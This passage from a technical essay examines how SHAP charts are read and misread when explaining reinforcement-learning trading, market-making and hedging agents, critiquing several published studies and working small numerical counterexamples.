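| Trades | 10% | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Holds | 90% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| All | 100% | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The last row is the average of the first two, weighted by their shares of the data, so splitting the average loses no information. Readers can also use the first two rows to work out the chart for a different mix of trades and holds.

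One sensible grouping is buys, sells and holds, each split into calm and volatile minutes. The analyst should choose the volatility threshold before looking at the SHAP values, to avoid picking the split that gives the most striking chart. The analyst should also use the same background data and explain the same output for every group, or the bars will differ for reasons unrelated to the policy. An agent that holds 90 per cent of the time makes only about 39 trades a day, perhaps a handful of them in volatile minutes, so small groups need data from more days.

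Splitting the rows by inventory doesn't restore the sign that absolute values remove. For the policies with margins b + q + t and 2bq + t, every absolute SHAP value is 1, so all the bars stay the same after the split. Signed averages within narrow groups can distinguish the two policies. Among decisions with a longer bid queue, the SHAP value of b averages +1 for the first policy whether the agent owns stock or is short, but for the second it averages +1 when the agent owns stock and −1 when it is short. This works because the analyst already suspected that inventory mattered, whereas methods that recover interactions can search for pairs of interacting features.

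## Reading direction and strategy from published trading charts

A SHAP scatter plot, also called a beeswarm plot, shows the signs that a bar chart of absolute values removes. It has one row per feature and one dot per explained decision. A dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value at that decision, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high (red) or low (blue). In *Learning to Hedge Swaptions*, Ahmadi and Godin (2025) read the direction of a feature's influence from position and colour together, and its strength from how widely the dots spread.

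If the explained output is the buy-sell margin, dots to the right of zero favour buying. For the policy with margin 2b, the red dots lie at +2 and the blue dots at −2. The policy with margin −2b had the same bar, but its red dots lie at −2 and its blue dots at +2.

Scatter plots also hint at how features combine. In the two-feature trader's plot, the red dots in b's row all have b = +1 but lie at both 0.5 and 1.5, so b's effect must depend on something else. For the policy with a margin of 2bq + t, b's row has red and blue dots at both +1 and −1. This pattern distinguishes it from the policy with a margin of b + q + t, which had the same bars.

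But the plot doesn't show which features work together. Let m be the sign of recent momentum, and suppose b, q, t and m are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Two policies with margins of 2bq + 2tm and 2bt + 2qm have identical scatter plots, with both colours at +1 and −1 in every row. When b and q are positive and t and m are negative, the first policy has a margin of 4 and the second −4.

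Another easy mistake is to treat a dot on the right as a buy. If the average margin is −3, a total contribution of +2 brings it to −1, so the policy still prefers to sell. Ahmadi and Godin found that each feature pushed the positions of two of their agents in the same direction, yet one agent held a positive position on average and the other a negative one.

Blue usually means low compared with the feature's other values in the plot, so treating it as negative is also a mistake. If the price rose all day, even the blue momentum dots may represent a rising price.

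### Naming a strategy from its dots

In one of the first studies to apply SHAP to a stock-trading agent, Kumar, Vishal and Ravi (2022) explained single decisions. Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023), in *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, used scatter plots to describe whole strategies. They asked whether training on price bubbles changes how an agent trades, and whether that change makes later bubbles less likely.

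They simulated a market for one stock in ABIDES. The stock has a fundamental value, a simulated series that represents what it is worth and tends to return to its long-run average. The market contains

- 50 value agents, which observe the fundamental value approximately and buy when the price is below it
- 500 noise agents, which place a few random orders a day
- 8 momentum agents, which buy when the average price over the last 5 minutes is above the 30-minute average
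- 5 herding agents, which follow price momentum with market orders and so move the price quickly
- a market maker.

The herding agents inflate the bubbles, and the scenarios without bubbles have no herding agents. To burst a bubble, the simulation stops the herding agents from placing orders after 12,000 seconds (3 hours and 20 minutes), and the value agents then push the price back. Zhu and colleagues count an upward bubble from when the short-term average price rises above the long-term average until the short-term average falls below it again. They also require the price to exceed the fundamental value by 2 per cent in the main part of the bubble.

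The learning agent acts once a minute and can buy a fixed quantity, sell it or hold. It observes nine features: its holding, the difference between the volumes at the best bid and ask, 30-minute volatility, the mid-price, and five momentum features. The momentum features compare the 5-minute average price with the averages over 30, 60, 90, 120 and 180 minutes. The reward is the change in the value of the agent's cash and stock.

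Zhu and colleagues used PPO to train five agents, with bubbles in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the training scenarios. Each agent then traded in 1,000 test runs, using random seeds selected in advance to produce bubbles. The table compares the agents trained with bubbles in 0 and 100 per cent of scenarios.

| Average over the test runs | No bubbles in training | Bubbles in all training scenarios |
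|---|---|---|
| Profit, as a share of starting cash | 44.6% | 98.8% |
| Gap between price and fundamental value in a bubble | 7,936 | 6,366 |
| Duration of a bubble | 68 minutes | 50 minutes |

The first agent's profit varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 275 per cent of its starting cash. Over 1,000 runs, this gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points, far less than the 54-point gap in average profit. Statistical tests across all five agents also found differences in the number, size and duration of bubbles. The share of runs without a bubble rose steadily with the amount of bubble training. Only one agent was trained at each level, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gaps, but they are less likely to produce a steady trend.

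To compare the strategies, Zhu and colleagues ran the two extreme agents through one example scenario with an upward bubble and plotted SHAP values for every decision. For the agent trained without bubbles, imbalance was the most important feature, followed by the agent's own holding, and 60-minute momentum was also important. A bid queue longer than the ask queue, a low holding and a rising price all favoured buying. Zhu and colleagues called this a momentum-based strategy.

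For the agent trained only on bubbles, imbalance ranked second and its dots covered a narrower range. The 120- and 180-minute momentum features had a large influence, and high values favoured selling. Zhu and colleagues concluded that this agent acts like a value trader.

### Which way is "buy"?

In both plots, negative SHAP values mean "buy". The paper lists the actions in the order buy, hold, sell, so the explained output was probably a numeric action code in which buying had the lowest number, although a plot of the sell logit would also show reasons to buy as negative values. If the output was a code, a reader can't distinguish holding from an even mix of buying and selling in the plots.

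A reader who got the sign convention wrong and assumed that positive values meant "buy" would conclude that the first agent traded against the trend and the second followed it, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found.

### Momentum trader and value trader

The label "momentum trader" fits only part of the first plot. The top feature describes the order book rather than past prices, and the second, the agent's holding, pulls its position back towards zero. The simulation's own momentum agents compare 5-minute and 30-minute averages. The learning agent could observe the same comparison, but Zhu and colleagues emphasise the 60-minute version. The five momentum features overlap heavily, so how SHAP divides credit among them depends on the rule for filling in absent features, which the paper doesn't give. It would be more accurate to say that the agent follows order-book pressure and the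 recent trend while limiting its position.

The label "value trader" is harder to justify from the plot, because the fundamental value isn't among the nine features. The plot shows a contrarian rule of selling after a long rise. This rule looks like value trading in this market because the simulated bubbles end with the price returning to the fundamental value. If the fundamental value itself rose by 3 per cent over three hours and the price rose with it, a contrarian would sell, but a value trader would have no reason to, because the price would still be fair.

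The agent might still have an indirect clue to the fundamental value. That value tends to return to the same average, so an unusually high mid-price suggests that the stock is overpriced. But Zhu and colleagues base their reading on long-term momentum, not the mid-price. It's fair to say that the agent behaves like a value trader in this simulation, but their stronger claim, that its strategy mainly relies on the stock's intrinsic value, goes beyond the evidence.

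Comparing the two plots is also difficult because the agents changed the market. The first agent bought as the price rose, and the price moved twice as far from the fundamental value as it did without a learning agent. The second agent sold, and the price stayed within 1 per cent of the fundamental value. The two networks therefore received different momentum and imbalance values. The second agent's narrower range of imbalance dots may partly reflect a more balanced order book rather than a weaker response to imbalance. Because the example bubble pushed the price up, the plots don't show how either agent trades when a bubble pushes the price down, although the training scenarios included both kinds.

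The 1,000 test runs are better evidence about behaviour. They support the claim that agents with more bubble training do more to suppress bubbles and earn higher average profits in bubble-prone markets. But the runs don't show which features are responsible. The second agent might sell during a bubble because of long-term momentum, the mid-price or its own large holding, and the effect on the bubble could be the same.

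The test runs also don't establish the abstract's claim that the first agent makes bubbles worse. That claim rests on the example scenario, which includes a price path without a learning agent for comparison. For the 1,000 runs, Zhu and colleagues compare the agents only with one another. Even with the first agent trading, more than 35 per cent of the runs contained no bubble, although the seeds had been selected to produce one. The agent may well amplify some bubbles, but it didn't do so in every run.

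### Separate attributions for the bid and the ask

In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain agents that set quotes instead of choosing whether to buy or sell. Each agent is a market maker that decides every minute how far to place its bid and ask from the mid-price and how much to offer to trade at each. It observes the last ten values of 14 variables, including inventory, returns, the number and size of recent buy and sell trades, and the time to the close. Some agents, called robust, learn to prepare for markets that behave worse than their model predicts, while the others, called greedy, learn as if the model were accurate.

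The researchers tested the agents on four US stocks in 2019 and 2020 and calculated Shapley values for each of the four outputs. Trade flow and the time to the close mattered most. Sell-trade features had more influence on the bid, and buy-trade features had more on the ask. This makes sense because the market maker's bid fills when someone sells.

One combined chart could have hidden this pattern. For example, if the bid had an importance of 0.9 and the ask 0.3 in sell trades, and the reverse were true in buy trades, the bid and ask would both average 0.6.

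The charts plot only absolute Shapley values, so they don't show whether heavy selling makes the agent move its bid closer to the mid-price or further away. Chen and colleagues ran a separate simulation that suggests an answer. They trained agents in a stable market, then tested them in markets with many more sell orders or many more buy orders. The table gives the greedy agent's average distances from the mid-price.

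| Simulated market | Distance of bid | Distance of ask |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| More sell orders | 0.128 | 0.068 |
| More buy orders | 0.070 | 0.125 |

With more sell orders, the agent moved its bid about 54 per cent further from the mid-price and its ask slightly closer, and with more buy orders it did the opposite. This fits the asymmetry in the Shapley values and adds the direction of the effect, which those values leave out. The support is indirect because these agents learned in a simulation, while the Shapley values come from agents trained on real market data. The cause is also uncertain. In the market with more sell orders, the greedy agent ended the day with an average inventory of 125, compared with 8 in the stable market, so it may have moved its bid away because it already owned too much stock.

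Chen and colleagues also found that greedy and robust agents had similar Shapley values, and concluded that robustness mainly shifts the level of the quotes without changing which features drive them. The agents' behaviour on the real data gives this some support, since the robust agents' quotes followed much the same pattern through the day as the greedy agents' quotes, but for smaller quantities.

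The Shapley values alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. Adding a constant to an output doesn't change its SHAP values, so the charts would look the same after a shift in level. Because they show absolute values, they would also look the same if every effect reversed direction. In their main analysis, the researchers argue that robustness changes how the agent responds to market conditions and doesn't merely shift its average quotes, a difference that absolute values can hide.

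### The spread of the dots and the amount of trading

A swaption is an option to enter an interest-rate swap, a contract that exchanges fixed interest payments for variable ones. Ahmadi and Godin trained agents to hedge a sold swaption by adjusting positions in other swaps every month for five years. The agents observe the level, slope and curvature of the yield curve (interest rates for different lengths of time), the value of the hedging portfolio and the time left.

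The study compares three training objectives. The first penalises every hedging error, gain or loss. The second penalises only shortfalls, and the third penalises the average of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. For each objective, Ahmadi and Godin plotted SHAP values for positions in two swaps, using 3,000 randomly chosen observations. Because the outputs are quantities, a dot on the right means a larger position.

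The level of interest rates was very important for all three agents. The worst-outcomes agent had a much narrower range of SHAP values than the other two, which Ahmadi and Godin took to mean that it makes far smaller adjustments to its positions. They checked this against the total of all position changes over the five years, averaged over 100,000 simulated paths. With two swaps, the totals were 9.9 for the agent that penalises every error, 6.9 for the shortfall agent and 4.4 for the worst-outcomes agent.

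This is useful independent evidence, because SHAP values can span a wide range even when there is little trading. A position that moves steadily from −1 to 1 over 60 months changes by a total of 2. A position that alternates between −1 and 1 every month covers the same range but changes by a total of 118.

Comparing the spread of dots between outputs is less informative. The dots for the second swap spread much more widely than those for the first, but the second swap runs for two years instead of ten, so its price moves less and the agent needs larger positions for the same protection. The panels also use different horizontal scales, so readers have to check the axes before comparing them.

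Some of the other interpretations have less support. The shortfall agent takes a larger position in the first swap when its portfolio is worth more. Ahmadi and Godin's explanation is that an agent with a cushion can take more risk, since its objective doesn't penalise gains. They also measured each agent's exposure to the yield-curve factors and found that different objectives lead to different patterns of risk-taking. But they grouped the paths by whether the swaption ended up with a positive payoff, not by portfolio value, so this analysis doesn't test their explanation directly.

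They also say that observing the portfolio value helps the agents outperform standard hedges, which ignore it. With two swaps, the agent that penalises every error had a smaller typical error than the best standard hedge (0.0080 against 0.0089). SHAP shows that the agent uses the portfolio value, but not that using it improves the hedge. To test that, the researchers would have to train another agent without that input and compare the results.

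The choice of replacement values for absent features adds further uncertainty. Ahmadi and Godin used random noise instead of recorded values. In their model, shocks to the level of the yield curve are negatively correlated with shocks to its slope and curvature, so independent noise can create yield curves that the simulation would rarely produce.

### Current holdings and trading inertia

When trading is expensive, a sensible agent should leave small errors in its position uncorrected. Fathi and Hientzsch (2023), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents*, looked for this behaviour in an agent that hedges a 30-day option on a stock. The agent observes the time, the stock price, the option price, its stock holding and the option's delta, which is how much the option price changes when the stock price rises by 1. Delta is also the number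 of shares a standard hedge would hold.

In a simulated market without trading costs, delta had the highest global importance. With trading costs, the current holding moved up to second place. Fathi and Hientzsch interpreted this as trading "inertia", in which the agent doesn't trade within a band around its current position.

This interpretation assumes that the explained output is the agent's new holding. The standard hedge sets the new holding to delta regardless of what the agent held before, so a long bar for the current holding would show that the agent departs from that hedge. If the output were the trade size, even the standard hedge would depend on the current holding, because the trade is delta minus that holding.

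The bar also doesn't show direction. With inertia, a larger current holding should lead to a larger new holding, which a scatter plot would show as red dots on the right. An agent can have inertia without a no-trade zone, and the current holding matters in either case. If the current holding is 50 shares and the delta hedge is 60, an agent with a no-trade zone might stay at 50, whereas one that always makes half the correction would move to 55.

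The agent's trades provide better evidence. On day 15, with trading costs, the standard deviation of its position changes was 9.4, compared with 12.4 for the standard hedge. A plot of its trades against the gap between its holding and delta shows that it often left part of the gap uncorrected. This supports inertia in a broad sense, though smaller trades alone would also be consistent with an agent that makes partial corrections.

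However, the two pieces of evidence may describe different agents. The text about the SHAP chart gives a cost parameter of 0.1, meaning that trading costs at least 10 per cent of the value traded, but the figures showing the trades give 0.01, or about 1 per cent. One of the numbers could be a misprint.

Another result in the same paper weakens the SHAP evidence. When Fathi and Hientzsch removed delta from the observation and retrained the agent, the features ranked in the same order with a cost parameter of 0.01 as with no costs, so the current holding didn't move up the ranking. Its rise in the main chart may depend on the higher cost, on having delta as an input, or on both.

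## Comparing two policies trained with different information

Dwarakanath and colleagues also compared importance charts for agents trained under different conditions, but varied the agents' information instead of the trading costs. They wanted to know whether markets work better when everyone learns about recent trades quickly.

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It trains agents with different rewards and uses SHAP to check that each relies on the signals its objective implies. Such a comparison needs more evidence than interpreting a single chart does, because any other difference between the policies can also change the bars.

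### The delayed-trades experiment

Two agents, a market maker and a principal trader, learn together in the simulated market. The market maker must always offer both to buy and to sell, and chooses only the half-spread, which applies to both orders. The principal trader (the trader described earlier) represents a firm that trades similar volumes without this obligation. In the formal model it can place orders on both sides at once, but in the experiments it can only buy, sell or hold. Of the 24 background traders, 20 trade at random and four follow momentum or an outside estimate of the stock's value.

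Trade reports reach both learners δ minutes late, while their other inputs arrive immediately. At minute t, an observation covering M minutes of trading includes the trades from minute t − M − δ to minute t − δ. With a delay of 180 minutes, the latest report at 2 p.m. covers trading at 11 a.m., and no reports from the current day arrive before 12:30 p.m. With a delay of 390 minutes, none of the current day's reports arrive before the market closes.

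For each delay, Dwarakanath and colleagues used PPO to train a new market maker and a new principal trader, then ran the pair for 500 test days.

| As the delay grows | Market maker | Principal trader |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | Rises | Falls |
| Average half-spread | Rises almost steadily | Rises almost steadily, but stays below the market maker's |
| Share of minutes spent holding | Not applicable | Rises |

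The profits at a delay of 390 do not follow the general trend. The researchers attribute the trend to the principal trader being able to act on fresh trade data by choosing a side, while the market maker has to keep quoting on both. They also measured social welfare by multiplying average profit by a factor that shrinks as profits become more unequal. Social welfare was highest at a delay of 300, so they suggest that partial transparency may be best.

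### The substitution claim

The SHAP charts show feature importance for the principal trader's order side at two delays. With no delay, quoted volume ranks first and traded volume fourth. At a delay of 180, the bars for traded volume and traded price are shorter and the bar for quoted volume is longer. Dwarakanath and colleagues conclude that the trader uses quoted volume "as a substitute for traded volume" when trade reports are late.

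This claim is plausible because a long bid queue tends to go with recent buying, so a trader without recent trade data could get some of the same information from the queues. But the claim also implies that the delay caused the longer bar and that quoted volume now supplies information that traded volume used to supply, and the two charts don't show either.

The paper leaves out several details that a reader would need to check this.

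| Unstated detail | Why it matters for the comparison |
|---|---|
| Explained output | A logit, a probability and an action code react differently when the trader holds more often |
| SHAP estimator | Without its settings, readers can't judge how much of the change is sampling error |
| Background data and replacement rule | The two charts may measure departures from different averages, or divide credit between correlated features differently |
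| Number of observation-action pairs | The bars have no margin of error |
| Variation across training runs | A second policy trained with the same delay might have given a different chart |

### Other ways to get the same charts

One possible explanation is a change in the scale of the logits. If every logit doubles, every SHAP value and every bar doubles too, because SHAP values are linear in the model's output, but the most probable action stays the same in every state. For example, logits of 2, 0 and 1 become 4, 0 and 2, which raises the probability of buying from 67 to 87 per cent. Doubling alone can't explain the published charts, because it would also lengthen the traded-volume bar. Doubling combined with a weaker response to traded volume could, as in this made-up example.

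| Feature | Importance with no delay | Importance with a delay of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted volume | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Spread | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Inventory | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Traded volume | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The bars for quoted volume, spread and inventory have all doubled, so nothing here suggests that quoted volume in particular has replaced the trade data. In the real charts, readers would need to check whether the other undelayed features grew in the same proportion, because the paper's text mentions only quoted volume.

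The trader also holds more when data is late, so holds make up more of the decisions being averaged. Suppose quoted volume has an importance of 0.4 in trades and 1.0 in holds, and traded volume has 0.8 in trades and 0.2 in holds. If the share of holds rises from 40 to 70 per cent, quoted volume's bar grows from 0.64 to 0.82 and traded volume's shrinks from 0.56 to 0.38. Both bars change in the same direction as in the published results, although neither feature's importance has changed within trades or within holds.

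The bars can also differ because the policies visit different states. As in the earlier inventory example, the same policy gets a longer bar for a feature that varies more. The two markets probably have different order books, because both learners place their orders further from the mid-price when data is late. Dwarakanath and colleagues normalised the observations before training, which might remove differences in how much the features vary. But if they normalised separately at each delay, bars of the same length could represent different responses per share.

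The delay also changes the trade features directly. At a delay of 180, the policy makes the first 180 of its 390 daily decisions before it receives any report from that day. The paper doesn't specify what the network receives in those minutes. If it is a constant zero, a feature that used to be +1 or −1 with equal probability is now 0 in 46 per cent of rows. With a coefficient of 1, the feature's bar falls from 1 to 0.54 even if the policy responds to it in the same way.

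The market maker also learns with late data, which further complicates the comparison. Its quotes may become more or less informative, and the principal trader may rely more on quoted volume for that reason. That would be a real change in the trader's policy, but the trader would not be using quoted volume to replace its own missing data.

The replacement rule could produce the whole pattern without any change in the policy. The earlier trader, with a margin of 3b, uses the queue signal b and ignores the trade signal t. When the two signals agree 90 per cent of the time, conditional replacement gives b an importance of 2.04 and t an importance of 1.2. If t instead arrives three hours late and agrees with b only half the time, the signals are independent and the importances become 3 and 0, even though the trader follows the same rule. Marginal replacement gives 3 and 0 in both cases. Dwarakanath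 and colleagues don't say which replacement rule they used, but if they used the SHAP package in the usual way, it was probably marginal replacement, which avoids this problem.

### How much two training runs can differ

Even with a perfect pair of charts, the differences between the two policies could be due to chance. The confidence intervals around the profits come from the 500 test days, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the agents were trained again.

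*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) examines how much policies can differ when only the random seed changes. The researchers trained 100 networks to imitate the same expert in a simulated taxi task, and 82 of them behaved identically on five jobs. The paper lists feature rankings for 21 of these. The same features come first and fifth in every ranking, but fuel and the taxi's two coordinates come second to fourth in varying order. The full set probably varies more, because the list includes only rankings shared by at least two policies.

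These differences mattered in unfamiliar conditions. When the task grew from five jobs to seven, the chance of finishing ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across five policies that had behaved identically with five jobs. However, the rankings come from saliency, which measures the effect of a small change in each input, and SHAP rankings might vary more or less.

Evidence from supervised models is mixed on how stable SHAP feature rankings are across random seeds. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports average rank correlations between seeds of 0.99 for a random forest and 0.91 for a neural network, where 1 means identical rankings. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares 190 pairs of seeds and finds correlations of 0.92 for a linear model but only 0.76 to 0.79 for tree-based models, mainly because unimportant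 features change places. A top-ranked feature is therefore likely to stay near the top when the seed changes.

That is reassuring about quoted volume ranking first when there is no delay, but it is much weaker evidence for the substitution claim, which depends on the length of a bar, not its rank. PPO runs may also differ from one another more than supervised models do, because each run generates its own training data.

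Performance can vary a lot with the random seed alone. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) tested a PPO learner that searches for trading signals. With the same settings and test data, the learner's Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) was +1.33 with one seed and −3.06 with another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a finding that comparing algorithms on Atari games by point estimates from five runs per task gives false positives more than half the time.

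The closest parallel to comparing two delays comes from outside trading. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two training objectives, with three seeds each, by measuring how strongly one part of a model's output depends on another. The measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under the first objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the second. A researcher with one run of each could have found that the second objective lowered the measure by as much as 0.047 or raised it by as much as 0.180.

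Repeating a comparison in different markets also helps, because a difference that persists is less likely to be due to one unlucky run. Chen and colleagues did this with their greedy and robust market makers.

### Which parts of the claim hold up

The behavioural results are the strongest part of the study. The principal trader's half-spread and share of holds change fairly steadily across a range of delays, with new policies trained for each delay. Chance differences between runs would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The fall in the trader's profit is also fairly convincing, but it reflects both the trader's loss of information and the market maker's adaptation.

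The shorter bars for traded volume and traded price are believable too. Three-hour-old trade data should be less useful for deciding whether to buy or sell, and the trader has no same-day reports for almost half the day. It is uncertain how large the drop is and how much of it the policy learned.

The two charts show the longer bar for quoted volume, but they don't establish that substitution explains it. Dwarakanath and colleagues state that explanation as a finding, though it is only a reasonable hypothesis.

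### A comparison that could show substitution

The comparison first requires several training runs at each delay. Suppose the length of the quoted-volume bar has a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, and the delay increases its mean length by 0.15. The standard error of the difference is 0.28 with one run per delay, nearly twice the effect, but falls to 0.09 with ten independent runs per delay.

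Using the same seeds at both delays can reduce the standard error further. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds. Under one objective, the basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95 per cent interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when comparing runs with the same seed, but −0.097 to 0.018 when treating all runs as independent. The gain depends on how strongly results with the same seed are correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, pairing would cut the standard error in the trading example from 0.09 to 0.06. Pairing wouldn't help if the correlation were zero, and would increase the standard error if it were negative.

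Reporting the range of each feature's bar among policies with similar profits is also useful. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) recommends studying how much any well-performing model relies on a feature, because equally good models can rely on it to different degrees. If the ranges for the two delays overlap heavily, charts from one policy at each delay are weak evidence of the delay's effect.

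Some runs should delay the principal trader's trade reports but not the market maker's, to isolate the effect of the trader's own loss of information. If quoted volume becomes more important only when the market maker's reports are also delayed, the cause is more likely a change in the quotes.

The analyst should then compute SHAP values for both policies on the same states. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) compares game-playing and driving agents by letting one agent act and checking what the other would do in each state. It then swaps the roles, because the acting agent determines which states come up. For the traders, the analyst would record days traded by each policy and explain both policies on both sets of days. Both policies would receive the same market history, each with the trade delay it was trained on. The results below, for the quoted-volume bar, are invented.

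| Policy explained | Days led by the no-delay policy | Days led by the delayed policy |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Delay of 180 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

When each policy is explained only on its own days, the bar grows from 1.00 to 1.50 for the delayed policy. On the same days, the delayed policy's bar is only 5 to 7 per cent longer, so most of the increase comes from differences in the states the policies reach. A weakness of using the same days is that the policy that isn't leading is explained on inventories it might never have built up.

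Both policies also need the same background data, as the example of the calm and volatile days showed. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the training seed and the SHAP background sample separately. Retraining the model generally changed individual explanations more than recalculating SHAP did on their smaller datasets, but less on the larger ones. A trading study should therefore repeat both the training and the SHAP calculation.

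An analyst can correct for the doubled logits by dividing each bar by the standard deviation of the explained output, as in the formula for combining outputs. Doubling every logit then leaves the result unchanged. Amitai and Amir rescale Q-values for a similar reason, since two agents' values may not be on the same scale.

But this correction can falsely suggest substitution. Suppose the margin is 2b + 2t with no delay and 2b with late data, where b and t are independent signs. The response to b is the same in both cases, but the margin's standard deviation falls from 2.83 to 2, so the normalised bar for b rises from 0.71 to 1. Comparing quoted volume with the other undelayed features avoids this problem. In the doubled-logits example, the ratio of quoted volume to spread is 1.25 at both delays, which correctly indicates no substitution. The ratio can miss a real substitution if the trader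 also starts relying more on spread, so it's best to report it alongside the raw and normalised bars.

The direction of the response matters too. The no-delay policy may tend to buy after other traders have been buying, and the bid queue may usually be long at those times. If so, a policy that uses the queue as a substitute should lean towards buying when the bid queue is long, but one that leans towards selling when it is long could have an equally long bar in the feature importance chart.

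The last step is to hold quoted volume at a fixed value while each trained policy trades, so that the policy cannot respond to changes in it. Suppose this reduces average profit from 100 to 85 with no delay and from 70 to 40 with a delay of 180. The loss is twice as large under delay, which would support the claim that the delayed policy depends more on quoted volume. If the delayed policy's profit instead fell from 70 to 55, the loss would be 15 for both policies, and the test would give the claim little support.

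Blinding tests what a trained policy depends on, but a policy trained without quoted volume might have found another way to trade. A more direct test of substitution is to train policies with and without quoted volume at each delay. Let V be the average profit of a policy trained with the listed inputs, plus all the other undelayed features. Quoted volume is a substitute for recent trade data if

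V(quoted volume, recent trades) − V(recent trades) < V(quoted volume, late trades) − V(late trades)

If quoted volume replaces the missing trade reports, it should add more profit when the trade data is late. If it adds the same amount at both delays, the trader benefits from it, but not as a replacement for those reports.

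## Testing the ranking against behaviour and profit

Blinding and retraining can also test the importance chart of a single policy. A SHAP value measures how far a feature moves one output from its average. It doesn't follow that a feature with a short bar can be ignored, or that one with a long bar is responsible for the profit, though readers often draw both conclusions from the chart.

### A zero bar for the feature that decides the trade

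In the earlier example where b had a bar of zero, b and t agreed in every recorded decision, so the agent didn't need b as long as the two kept agreeing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a worse case is possible, in which a feature's SHAP value is zero at every recorded observation even though the output changes with that feature within the recorded data.

Their main example has two features whose recorded values form a ring when plotted against each other, with no data inside or outside it. The output varies with both features around the ring, but one feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it. Marginal replacement creates many combinations that fall off the ring. The researchers could set the outputs there freely, and they chose values that cancel the feature's real effect.

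A three-by-three grid is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the queue signal b and the trade signal t can each be −1, 0 or +1, and exactly one of them is 0 at every recorded decision. We assume the four combinations this allows are equally common. The table gives the policy's buy-sell margin for each combination, with brackets around the margins for combinations that never occur.

| | t = −1 | t = 0 | t = +1 |
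|---|---|---|---|
| b = +1 | (−3) | 1 | (−3) |
| b = 0 | 0 | (0) | 0 |
| b = −1 | (3) | −1 | (3) |

In the recorded data, the margin always equals b. The policy prefers buying when the bid queue is longer and selling when it is shorter. Now take the decision with b = +1 and t = 0, and work out the coalition values under marginal replacement:

- With nothing known, the average margin is 0.
- With only b known, t is 0 half the time and −1 or +1 the other half, so the average is (1 − 3)/2 = −1.
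- With only t known, the positive and negative values of b cancel, and the average is 0.
- With both known, the margin is 1.

The queue signal contributes −1 when it comes first and +1 when it comes last, so its SHAP value is 0. The trade signal contributes 0 when it comes first and 2 when it comes last, so its SHAP value is 1. The decision with b = −1 is the mirror image, and both features get zero in the other two cases. The finished chart shows 0 for b and 0.5 for t, although b alone determines whether the policy buys or sells.

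Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples using a linear program, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints. They could use one because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They required the feature's SHAP value to be zero wherever data occur, then maximised the difference between the outputs at two points that differ only in that feature.

Exact cancellation is unlikely by accident, but partial cancellation could easily make a feature's bar too short, because training doesn't control how a network responds to order books that never occur. Someone could also arrange the cancellation deliberately. The paper cites earlier work that used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

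Conditional replacement avoids the problem in this example because it uses only recorded combinations. It gives b a bar of 0.5 and t a bar of 0.

### When a small bar does justify dropping a feature

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the inference is valid if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination of the values that the features take individually, including combinations that never occur in the recorded data. The output then doesn't depend on the feature at any of these combinations. The grid example fails this condition at its corners, such as b = +1 and t = +1, where the SHAP value of b is −2.

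The proof uses the fact that a SHAP value is a weighted average of the coalition values that include the feature, minus a weighted average of those that leave it out. The average without the feature can't depend on it, so if the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the average with the feature can't depend on it either. The difficult step is to show that this averaging never hides a dependence in the original function.

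Bars are rarely exactly zero in practice. The earlier result about small bars on shuffled data covers this case, for outputs between 0 and 1 such as the probability of buying. If there are d features and one of them has a global importance of at most ε on the shuffled data, some function that ignores this feature satisfies

average squared difference from the original output < d² × ε

over those data. A version of the theorem covers KernelSHAP, with an extra term for the error from using a finite sample. It holds even if KernelSHAP is a poor approximation to the exact SHAP values.

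The guarantee is weak when there are many features. With 10 features and a threshold of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which still allows a typical error of ten percentage points in the probability of buying. With 40 features and a threshold of 0.001, the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because the squared difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. These are worst cases and the actual error may be much smaller, but the researchers don't recommend SHAP as the first choice for removing features.

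The bound also applies only to the shuffled data, not to the market. Suppose a policy receives the price from two data feeds and trades only if they agree. Each feed shows one of 100 equally likely prices, and the two always match in the recorded data. The margin is b when they match and 0 otherwise, where b is +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the price.

In the market, b determines the side of every trade, and its ordinary importance is 0.67. After shuffling, the feeds agree in only 1 per cent of rows, and b's importance falls to 0.01. An analyst who looked only at the shuffled chart might drop the policy's only trading signal. A feature should therefore be a candidate for removal only if its importance is small both before and after shuffling.

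### A feature that guarantees the output but scores zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give counterexamples that don't rely on impossible inputs. The simpler one has two features, x and y, each either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The output is 1 when x is 1. When x is 0, the output is 1.5 if y is 1 and −0.5 if y is 0.

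When both features are 1, knowing x is enough to guarantee the output, and y makes no difference once x is known. The average output is 0.75. If x comes first, it raises the average to 1, a contribution of +0.25. If y comes first, the average rises to 1.25, and x then lowers it to 1, a contribution of −0.25. SHAP averages the two contributions, so x gets a value of 0, while y gets 0.25. In a second example with three features, the feature that guarantees the output scores 0, while the two that can't change it score about 0.08 and −0.5.

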